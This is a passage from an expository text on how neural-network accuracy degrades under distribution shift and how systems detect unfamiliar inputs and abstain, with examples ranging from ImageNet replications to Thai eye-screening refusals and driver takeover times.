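Certifiers want evidence that a component will work under the conditions it will face. For a neural network, that means measuring how performance changes when those conditions change. Researchers made the best-known measurements between 2018 and 2021, mostly on networks that name the object in a photograph. Those networks are now obsolete, but they were from the first generation that companies put into products.

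### A second test for ImageNet

In the mildest of these experiments, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to keep conditions the same. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the steps that had produced the old one. They took photographs from Flickr, as before, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under nearly the same instructions. Every network they tested was less accurate on the 10,000 new photographs, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

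Chance cannot explain this drop, because with 10,000 photographs it moves a score by about one point at most. The newest networks tended to lose slightly less than the older ones, which is evidence against another explanation, overuse of the old test set. Researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the same pictures. If the designs had come to fit the quirks of those pictures, the newest networks should have lost the most, because they came after the most choosing. An extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed.

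That left the possibility that the new photographs were harder. Workers had seen grids of 48 pictures and marked the ones that showed a given object. A picture's selection frequency was the share of workers who marked it. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the test from the same pool and removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

| How the researchers chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
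|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% for every photograph | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varied by 14 points depending on how readily people had picked the pictures, although every picture was correctly labeled. The researchers also gave people a similar newly collected test for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs. The new pictures on which networks did worst did not noticeably lower human scores.

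Part of the reported drop comes from the matching itself. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that when only about ten workers judge a picture, a mediocre one sometimes gets a high score by luck. The raw pool from Flickr held more mediocre pictures than the old test set did, so matching on measured scores let in harder ones. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Their correction makes the networks look less fragile, but it does not help a developer much, because accuracy can still differ by more than ten points between two sets of correctly labelled photographs from the same website, and the developer cannot predict the second result from the first.

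### Odd poses, wrong rooms and bad weather

Collections like ImageNet are made up of photographs that people liked enough to post, so they tend to show chairs upright, from the front, in rooms where chairs belong. To get pictures without these regularities, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 online workers to take new ones at home for *ObjectNet*. Instructions on the worker's phone named an object and a randomly chosen room, camera angle and rotation, from four rooms, three angles and 50 rotations. A box drawn over the camera image showed how to line the object up. Because the rooms were random, associating kettles with kitchens would not help a network recognise them. The workers sent in 95,824 pictures, nearly a quarter of which were photographs of screens. Removing these and others that failed checks left 50,000 pictures in 313 classes.

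The researchers tested six leading networks, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Performance fell by 40 to 45%. The pictures were in some ways easier than ImageNet's, since the objects were mostly centred and rarely hidden behind anything, though a small share of the poses were difficult for people too. Training the networks on some of the ObjectNet pictures improved their scores only a little.

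*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) disputes the explanation that the drop on ObjectNet comes from the objects' poses. ImageNet networks learn mostly from pictures of single objects, while an ObjectNet picture shows part of a room, so the clutter might cause the drop instead. The study tested this by drawing boxes around the objects and giving the networks only the contents of the boxes. Scores rose, but a large drop remained.

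Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested the effect of pose alone by using computer models of objects, which they could render at any angle. They chose objects that networks recognised easily in their usual position. Across the full range of poses, the networks misclassified the objects in 97% of poses, and a slight turn could be enough to change an answer. In their best-known example, the network Inception-v3 labelled a photograph of a school bus lying on its side as a snowplow.

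The 97% failure rate covers all possible poses, but a car's camera sees buses the right way up nearly all the time. The rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a network fails on the road, though it does indicate how badly a network is likely to handle an overturned bus, which is when a driver needs it to work. Almost every pose that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled two other ImageNet networks (99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50). This overlap is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it appears, because two networks that each failed on 97% of poses for unrelated reasons would already share 97% of their errors. YOLOv3, which was trained on different photographs to locate objects, failed on 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, so using any of these three as a second network would have caught at most about a quarter of Inception-v3's mistakes.

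In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks on ImageNet test pictures damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and file compression, each at five strengths. They scored each network by its error rate on the damaged pictures as a percentage of AlexNet's. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, scored about 77, so it made roughly a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet. But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean pictures. When they counted only the errors that the damage added, it scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Several years of progress had made networks more accurate on clean pictures without reducing the accuracy they lost on damaged ones.

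### Why the decline can be gradual and the failure sudden

A gradual decline in average accuracy, like the one Lohn measured, can hide abrupt failures on single photographs. How gradual it looks depends on how much the photographs differ. For each photograph, let the margin m be the lead that the correct class has over its closest rival. Suppose that a disturbance of strength s lowers every margin by s. The answer is right as long as s is below m, and wrong as soon as s exceeds it. For a whole test set,

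accuracy at strength s = share of photographs with m > s

If the margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 98% without any disturbance, 84% at strength 1, 50% at strength 2 and 16% at strength 3. Accuracy falls gradually because the margins vary widely. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would still be above 99% at strength 1.7 but below 1% at strength 2.3. A gradual decline therefore partly reflects the variety of the test photographs. Real disturbances are less uniform than in this example, because they lower some margins more than others and may even raise a few.

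Shu reports 2026 figures for a network that classifies pictures of pets. It got 87.6% of 444 photographs right when they were clean and 34.7% right under the heaviest noise. Its answer changed for about 283 of the photographs (63.7%) and stayed the same for the other 161. At least 235 went from right to wrong. Someone who tested a single photograph would have seen the answer either stay the same or change, but not the 53-point fall in average accuracy.

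Average performance can also collapse if the shift is large enough. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested graph neural networks, which process points joined by links, on artificial data. Each point had six features, and the correct answer was a weighted sum of the six plus a little noise. Only one network was trained on corrupted answers, and corrupting 30% of them raised its mean squared error only slightly, from 3.49 to 3.65. When the researchers instead left the training data unchanged and shifted the test inputs by about five standard deviations, the same network's error grew about 249-fold, and the errors of three others grew 48- to 316-fold.

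Some of that growth in error comes from scale. If all six features rise by 5 and the weights average 1.5, the correct answers average 45, compared with zero in training, and larger numbers allow larger errors. But the correlation between the predictions and the correct answers also dropped by 73 to 89%, so the predictions largely stopped reflecting which points should score higher than others. Ordinary linear regression would have passed this test easily because the hidden rule was linear. The study is small, its results varied greatly from run to run, and few real shifts are as extreme as five standard deviations. Still, it shows that the same network can degrade gently under one kind of change and fail badly under another.

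### Accuracy on the line

When Recht and colleagues plotted each network's score on the new ImageNet test against its score on the old one, the points lay close to a straight line. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same pattern for many other shifts, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Where the pattern holds, a developer who knows the line can use a network's ordinary test score to predict its score in the new conditions.

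Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise, though they warn against taking it for the true explanation. Give every picture a difficulty τ and every network a skill k. The probability that the network gets the picture right is Φ(k − τ), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy on the whole set is

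accuracy = Φ( (k − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Now apply the inverse of Φ to the accuracy and call the result z, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For an old test with values μ₁ and σ₁ and a new one with μ₂ and σ₂, eliminating k gives

z(new) = u × z(old) + v

u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1)

The skill k no longer appears, so every network lies on the same line. If both tests have a standard deviation of 1 and the new pictures are harder by 0.5, then u is 1 and v is −0.35. A network that scores 76% on the old test then scores 64% on the new one, and a network that scores 90% drops to 82%. The better network loses 8 points and the weaker one loses 12, which resembles the ImageNet results.

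The model assumes that one number sums up a network's skill and that all networks find the same pictures hard. If networks with equal scores rely on different clues and the shift removes only some of those clues, the assumption fails and results should no longer follow the line. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relationship for tissue slides from a new hospital and for some kinds of artificial noise. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but those scores did not predict how the copies ranked on pixelated ones. The relationship reversed among the pneumonia detectors of Zech and colleagues, where the one with the best score at the original hospitals did worst in Indiana.

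A network on the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy in new conditions still does worse when conditions change. A remedy can move a network up the line, as any improvement in ordinary accuracy will, or lift it above the line, so that it loses less accuracy than other networks with the same ordinary score. Only the second makes a network more robust in the sense relevant to the argument about trust.

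### Training on altered copies

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. A developer might crop, tilt, darken or blur each photograph of a cat and still label it "cat". Training minimises the average loss over the training examples. The copies add new inputs to that average, so functions that go wrong at those inputs no longer fit as well. Pomerleau did this for ALVINN by generating 14 shifted views of the road from each camera image.

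The method depends on the developer knowing which alterations leave the answer unchanged. Mirroring a picture of a cat is safe, for example, but mirroring a road sign can make its arrow point the wrong way. The developer must also guess what kinds of pictures the network will meet. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Temme and colleagues trained networks on distorted pictures. The networks beat people on the exact type of distortion they had trained on but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not prepare a network for noise that changes every pixel a little, even though the two look much alike to a person.

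Training on more varied alterations of the pictures works better. The best CIFAR-10 network that Recht and colleagues tested was trained on a large, automatically chosen mix of alterations, and its accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5% on the new pictures. An older network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Most of this difference is explained by the best network's higher starting score. The straight line fitted to the networks' old and new scores predicts about 93.6% on the new pictures for a network that starts at 98.4%. The best network scored about two points higher than that, but the line is least reliable near its ends.

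### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training chooses the worst alteration it can find instead of a typical one. Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave it its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], where no entry of δ is larger than ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ is the change to the picture and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible (the maximum inside the brackets), and the developer looks for weights that keep this worst loss small (the minimum outside).

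Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the computer approximates it. It starts from a slightly altered picture and applies a small version of Goodfellow and colleagues' attack for several rounds. After each round, it moves any pixel changed by more than ε back to the limit. It then updates the weights on the altered picture as it would on an ordinary training example. With seven rounds per update, training takes about eight times as much computing as usual.

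On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network gets almost no pictures right under a strong attack that changes pixel values by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Madry and colleagues trained a network that still got about 46% right, but the training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from about 95% to 87%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the record under attack to about 74% by using larger networks and large amounts of artificial training data. They projected that with further scaling, accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels.

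These gains do not carry over reliably to natural changes. Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on their new CIFAR-10 pictures, and it lost almost exactly as much accuracy as an ordinary network that had started at the same level. This result covers only one network and one shift, but it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can either reduce or increase a network's reliance on a misleading feature. A guarantee about tiny changes to each pixel does not obviously help a network recognize an object in an unusual position, such as a bus lying on its side.

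### Very large and varied training data

The remedy that clearly lifted networks above the line was a much wider range of training data. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet together with their captions, and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The network learned to tell which caption belonged to which picture. To classify a new photograph, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest match, so it needs no ImageNet training at all. One version of CLIP happened to match the older network ResNet-101 on the ordinary ImageNet test, which makes the two easy to compare elsewhere:

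| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Re-collected ImageNet | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 25.2% | 60.2% |

On ObjectNet, the fall in accuracy shrank from about 44 points to 4 with CLIP. CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, including its use of language and its size. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues varied these factors separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022) and concluded that the diversity of the training pictures was the main cause of the improvement.

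CLIP's 400 million training pictures include many sketches and many oddly placed chairs, so much of what was new to ResNet-101 was probably familiar to CLIP. Its results therefore don't show that it had learned to cope with the unfamiliar. When Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on scanned handwritten digits, which were rare in its training data, it got 88% right, which is worse than a simple statistical formula applied to the raw pixels. Pretraining on this scale greatly widens the range of conditions a network is trained on, but the network can still do badly outside that range.

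Tuning a pretrained network to a particular dataset can also undo some of the benefit of pretraining. When Radford and colleagues fitted a new final layer to ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9 points, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. A company that tunes a large pretrained network to its own data may see its test score improve while the network gets no better, or even a little worse, in unfamiliar conditions.

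### When the world changes

A network that covers today's conditions well will still gradually fall out of date. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained networks on data up to a cutoff year and tested them on later years, repeating this for many cutoffs. In one dataset, the networks had to classify 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. Hairstyles, clothes and photographic quality changed greatly over that period.

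Convolutional networks were the most accurate on portraits from the period they had trained on, at nearly 93%, but their accuracy fell the most on later portraits, by almost 14 points on average. The smallest and simplest network, which was not designed to treat nearby pixels as related, lost only 7 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that accuracy on the training period does not predict how well a network will hold up on later portraits, and that the sharp, local details that make a network accurate are often the ones that go out of fashion.

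Better networks stayed ahead on later portraits on average, though by less than before the cutoff. The convolutional network lost more accuracy than the simple network but still got about 79% of later portraits right, while the simple network fell from 69% to 62%. Between these two, each extra point of accuracy before the cutoff corresponded to about 0.7 points after it. Their accuracies met only for the most distant years, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The networks differed in size as well as design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of design. On the re-collected ImageNet, by contrast, the gap between better and worse networks had widened slightly.

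Pretrained networks had an intermediate drop in accuracy. Holzinger and Colletti kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a final layer on the portraits. These networks lost 8 to 10 points, less than the convolutional ones, but started from a lower accuracy. This probably understates what pretraining can do, because the portraits were only 32 pixels wide and training just one layer makes weak use of a large network.

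How fast a network's performance falls over time depends heavily on the task. Most networks that sorted scientific abstracts from 2000 to 2025 into subject areas lost only about 3 points on a score that began near 98. The pretrained language network that supplied their inputs had already learned much of the vocabulary. Among networks that predicted star ratings from the text of product reviews, those that fitted the training years most closely declined fastest, as they had with the portraits. Companies usually deal with this problem by retraining regularly, but the study did not measure how much that would help.

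### Easy questions, asked more than once

Today's leading models have trained on so much text and so many pictures that it is hard to say what lies outside their training conditions. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether a model that can do something does it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, a model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those within a family differ only in details such as names, layout or colours.

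The researchers put every question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. For the stricter score, a model had to be right on four tries at each of the four questions in a family, 16 answers in all. If a model gets a question right on c of its six tries, the probability that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. Six correct answers give 1, five give 1/3 and four give 1/15, so a single slip costs a question two-thirds of its value. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. On this measure the five best models averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

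Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its mistakes were spread at random, it would get all 16 tries at a question right only 70% of the time. Its actual score on this stricter measure is higher because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Other models were more erratic. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind Astra on single tries but 29 points behind on the stricter measure. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right.

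The families also reveal failures like those on ObjectNet, in which a change that seems trivial to a person causes the model to fail. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them on only one of the four versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, giving 78 wrong answers to it and only 11 to the other three combined. The researchers had checked that all four versions used the same logic and were equally clear. Someone who had tested a model on the other three would have had no reason to expect it to fail the fourth.

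Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning helped much less on vision than on mathematical and rule-following tasks. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on those tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Careful reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model misread. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the usual solution to a well-known puzzle despite a changed detail, or accepted a false premise in the question. Giving the usual solution is a shortcut much like relying on the ditch in Pomerleau's example.

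These scores do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development and looked for failures that would strike people as absurd. A single person working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had dropped any that fewer than three out of four people could answer. The best models are already more accurate than that on a single try. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while the models did the reverse. Someone who judges a model by what people find easy will therefore expect it to be most reliable on vision, where it is weakest.

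Small error rates matter more for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds 98% of the time and no mistake is corrected, the whole task succeeds only 67% of the time. Real agents may do better because they can sometimes correct their mistakes. Kelly and colleagues tested only single questions, but they cite *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured agents directly. On several benchmarks, the agents' consistency from run to run and their tolerance of small changes to a task had improved more slowly than their average accuracy.

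## Can a system recognise unfamiliar inputs and hand them over?

Silent failures would matter less if a network could signal that an input was unlike its training data. A car could then slow down, and a program reading documents could pass the page to a clerk. Refusing to answer in this way is called abstention. Pomerleau built such a warning into his driving network in 1992, and in 1996 banks were using a network that abstained.

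### A network that redraws the road

In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau gave his network 960 extra output units, one for each point of the camera image, so that it had to redraw its input as well as produce a steering direction. Both tasks used the same hidden units. There were far fewer hidden units than image points, so they could not carry every detail. Training made them encode whatever appeared regularly in the training pictures, such as the position of the road's edges. That was enough to redraw a familiar road, but not one with an extra lane.

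To compare the camera image I with the redrawn image R, Pomerleau used their correlation:

ρ(I, R) = [mean(I × R) − mean(I) × mean(R)] / (σ_I × σ_R)

Here I × R multiplies the brightness of each point in one image by that of the corresponding point in the other, and σ is the standard deviation of the brightness values in an image. Take an image of four points with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1. If the network redraws it as 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, the copy is darker and has less contrast, but its edge is in the right place, and the correlation is (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.2) = 1. If the network redraws it as 0, 1, 0, 1, the correlation is 0. Pomerleau chose this measure because overall brightness and contrast could differ between the two images even on a familiar road. He called 1 − ρ the reconstruction error.

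He tested the idea on a quarter-mile drive that began on a one-lane path and ended on a two-lane street. The network had trained only for one-lane roads. At each point he compared its steering with a person's. Steering error and reconstruction error rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.92, and both were high at a fork and on the two-lane street. Much of this correlation could come from the one large change in the road, so the test is weaker evidence that the method would catch small mistakes on a familiar path.

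Pomerleau used reconstruction error, a measure of how poorly a network reproduces its input image, in several ways. The van drove more slowly when the error was high. If a rough map showed an intersection ahead, a sharp rise in the error confirmed that the van had reached it. The system could also run several networks at once and steer with whichever had the lowest error, which let the van drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). If the error was high for every network, none of them was suited to that road.

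He acknowledged that the method worked because the network had few hidden units and had trained on a narrow range of scenes. Redrawing the scene also forced the hidden units to encode things unrelated to steering, which might have made the driving worse, although he had not seen this happen. Giving the redrawing its own hidden units would avoid the problem, but he did not know whether a poor copy would then still predict poor steering. He had also tested the method only on driving. Later designers moved away from small networks and narrow training data. A deep network with millions of weights and varied training data may redraw even an unfamiliar scene quite well.

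### Checks that a machine declined to read

From June 1996, several American banks used a check reader sold by NCR. Its core was LeNet-5, a convolutional network that recognised single characters. Other software found the amount on the check and cut it into pieces that might be characters. LeNet-5 scored each piece as one of 95 characters or as "rubbish", and grammar rules removed any string that could not be an amount of money.

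The system was usually left with several possible readings of the amount on a check. Its confidence in the best one was that reading's share of their total weight. If "$150.00" had a weight of 9 and "$750.00" a weight of 1, the confidence was 0.9. If the confidence fell below a set threshold, the system sent the check to a person.

Banks considered such a machine worth buying once it read half of all checks correctly and misread no more than about 1%. On 646 machine-printed business checks, the new reader got 82% right, misread 1% and rejected 17%. An earlier system had got 68% right, with the same share of errors. For 10,000 checks, those shares mean:

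| | Read correctly | Misread | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' minimum | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 |
| Earlier system | 6,800 | 100 | 3,100 |
| New system | 8,200 | 100 | 1,700 |

The better network saved people from reading 1,400 checks but still left 100 misread, as many as before. These silent failures were about 1.2% of the 8,300 checks the machine accepted. The figure of 100 is rough because one per cent of 646 checks is only six or seven, so the true number of misread checks in 10,000 could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 200.

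The right threshold depends on what errors and refusals cost. If p is the probability that a reading is correct, E the cost of a misreading and R the cost of a clerk's time, accepting the reading costs (1 − p) × E on average. The machine should therefore refuse when

p < 1 − R/E

If a clerk costs 10 cents per check and a misreading costs $10, the confidence threshold for accepting a reading is 99%. But this assumes that readings with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. If only 80% of them are right, each accepted reading costs $2 on average, twenty times as much as asking the clerk.

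### Confidence, disagreement and distance

Later methods for deep networks mostly rely on one of three signals. The one that takes the least computation is the network's own confidence, as in the check reader: the system answers if its highest probability exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. But Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence can be highest far from its training data. Developers often correct confidence by temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by one number before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, a score lead of 4 gives a probability of 0.98, and dividing the scores by 2 reduces this to 0.88. Developers choose the number using held-out data from the familiar source, so it may not suit other data.

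Disagreement between networks is another sign that an input is unfamiliar. A developer can train an ensemble, a group of networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and average their probabilities. Suppose five networks put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. The average is 0.50, so the system can brake or call for help even though some of the individual answers are nearly certain. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with the same test score can differ on unfamiliar inputs, but networks that have all learned the same shortcut will agree on a wrong answer. A variant called dropout, which needs less computation, runs a single network many times with different units switched off at random and averages the results.

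The last signal is distance from the training data. The system records the activations in a hidden layer for all the training pictures and measures how far a new picture's activations lie from them. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for how much each activation normally varies. If the activations vary independently,

distance² = (h₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + (h₂ − μ₂)²/σ₂² + …

where h is an activation for the new picture, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation over the training pictures. A change of 4 in an activation with a standard deviation of 2 adds only 4 to the total. A change of 0.4 in one with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 16.

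### How the warnings fare when conditions change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of such methods under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They covered confidence and disagreement but not distance, and tested image networks on pictures distorted in 16 ways at five strengths. One of their measures was calibration error. To compute it, they grouped answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. If a network is 95% confident on each of 100 pictures and gets 75 right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

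On ImageNet, the gaps across all the distortions were:

| Method | Median gap | Gap exceeded by a quarter of the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Dropout | 4.3 points | 10.9 points |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

Every method got worse as the distortion grew, but the ensembles held up best. Size alone does not seem to explain their advantage, because doubling the width of a single network on the CIFAR-10 photographs brought no such gain. About five networks gave most of the benefit, using roughly five times the computation of one. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar pictures and mild distortions but fell behind on stronger ones. On ad-click data, it left the network worse calibrated under shift than it was with no correction.

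Inputs from classes the network had not been trained on were harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct, so a laboratory that abstained below 90% would still have accepted many wrong identifications.

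Newer detectors do better on some tests, but the best choice varies with the task. *SABRE* (2026) compared detectors on everyday photographs and on images of tissue. Detectors based on confidence were among the best on the photographs, but on tissue they did worse than chance, tending to rate ordinary samples as stranger than real outliers. Detectors that measure closeness to the training data stayed reliable on tissue. A hospital that chose its detector from a ranking on everyday photographs could therefore have installed one that does worse than chance on tissue.

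Distance-based methods can also miss unfamiliar features, especially ones that do not resemble what the network was trained to classify. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on networks including a skin-lesion classifier. The classifier had been trained on pictures without pen marks, and the methods had to detect pictures with them. The Mahalanobis distance method was much better at detecting red ink, which resembles a lesion, than black ink, which looks more out of place to a person. Across the real skin pictures, when the odd object's colour did not resemble a lesion's, AUC fell by an average of 7.1 points for methods based on hidden activations and 1.5 points for methods based on confidence.

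The distance formula suggests why. Colour varies a lot among the training pictures, so colour changes tend to fall on activations with a large standard deviation, where they add little to the distance. Anthony and colleagues found that removing the directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the difference for several methods. They also showed that the effect depends on what the network has learned to look at. With networks trained on chest X-rays, bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, but after they darkened the hearts in the training pictures, dark squares became easier. The misses matter because the skin classifier's own accuracy fell by 9 points on pictures with black ink and by 20 points on those with purple ink. Confidence methods had a smaller loss but were not better overall, since most of them were far worse than the best distance methods at noticing colour charts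 left in the picture.

A system should not refuse every unfamiliar input. A network may correctly label a sketch of a cat even if it looks very different from the training photographs, but it cannot correctly label an animal it has never learned, however clear the photograph. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested whether detectors could pick out new classes from a mix that also included familiar classes in changed styles. Existing methods had AUCs of about 0.50 to 0.69, where 0.50 is guessing. A new method, which checks the parts of an object and how they fit together, reached about 0.80. The full version handled at most one or two images a second, compared with 89 for a simple confidence detector, so it would be too slow for a car camera that takes ten images a second. A faster version does not detect new classes as well.

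It might seem simpler to alter the input slightly and see whether the answer changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tried this with six mild alterations, including small rotations, blur and noise. On clean pictures it was worse at finding errors than plain confidence, although for some networks it took 8 to 15 times as much computing. They proved that an alteration can change the answer only if

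margin ≤ √2 × movement

where the margin is the top class's lead over its closest rival and the movement is the overall size of the change in the class scores. The margin is already available without altering anything, and the movement turned out to say almost nothing more about whether an answer was right. The check did help when noise or an attacker had distorted the confidence itself. Under a weak attack, it separated altered pictures from clean ones with an AUC of 0.83, against 0.37 for confidence. But the benefit under noise did not carry over to kinds of shift that Kalita and Singh had not used when fitting the method.

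A company could instead estimate only how far a network's overall accuracy has dropped, without labelling any new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten ways of doing this on 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained networks. The methods worked for some shifts, such as artificial distortions, but not across the range of real ones. Detectors of every kind tend to be most reliable on the changes their developers anticipated, and training on altered copies has the same weakness.

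When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of such scenes but also flags 5% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 scenes, it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Someone who checks every alarm will find an unfamiliar scene about once in 50 tries.

### Refused patients in Thailand

Google found that refusals caused problems when it tried an eye-screening network in Thailand. The network looks for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. The network had been more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

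Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the system required. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system refused more than a fifth of the images. Patients with refused images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures, and they were most frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a refused picture.

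The designers had set the quality threshold to keep the results accurate, and it may have done so. Human readers also reject poor images. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* found that readers in an American programme called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. Patients with ungradable images usually get a referral because about half of them have a significant eye problem. The rejections were a serious problem in Thailand because it had too few specialists to see the patients. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or 2.7 million. If the system rejected images from a fifth of them and all those patients went to retinal specialists, each specialist would see 2,700 extra patients a year.

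In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) wrote that her team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed images the network had refused, alongside the patient's records, before deciding on a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it took up the time of the specialists whose workload the network was meant to reduce.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger Thai study, supports the same conclusion. It covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and the network was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Nearly a third of the patients were referred, some for eye disease and others because of poor eyesight or an ungradable image. Specialists also reread every image as a safety measure, so the study did not show what would happen without them. Retinal Physician's *AI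 screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images in the Thai screening were rejected, a range so wide that one clinic's experience is little help in predicting another's workload.

### Handing over the wheel

When a system refuses a photograph, a person can review it the next day, but a driver has to take over a car much sooner. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of research on drivers who take over from an automated system, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers tended to respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were doing something else, especially if it took concentration.

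The rule-based brake described earlier needed 35 metres at 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds. If a driver needs 2.72 seconds to take over and then brakes just as hard, the distance becomes

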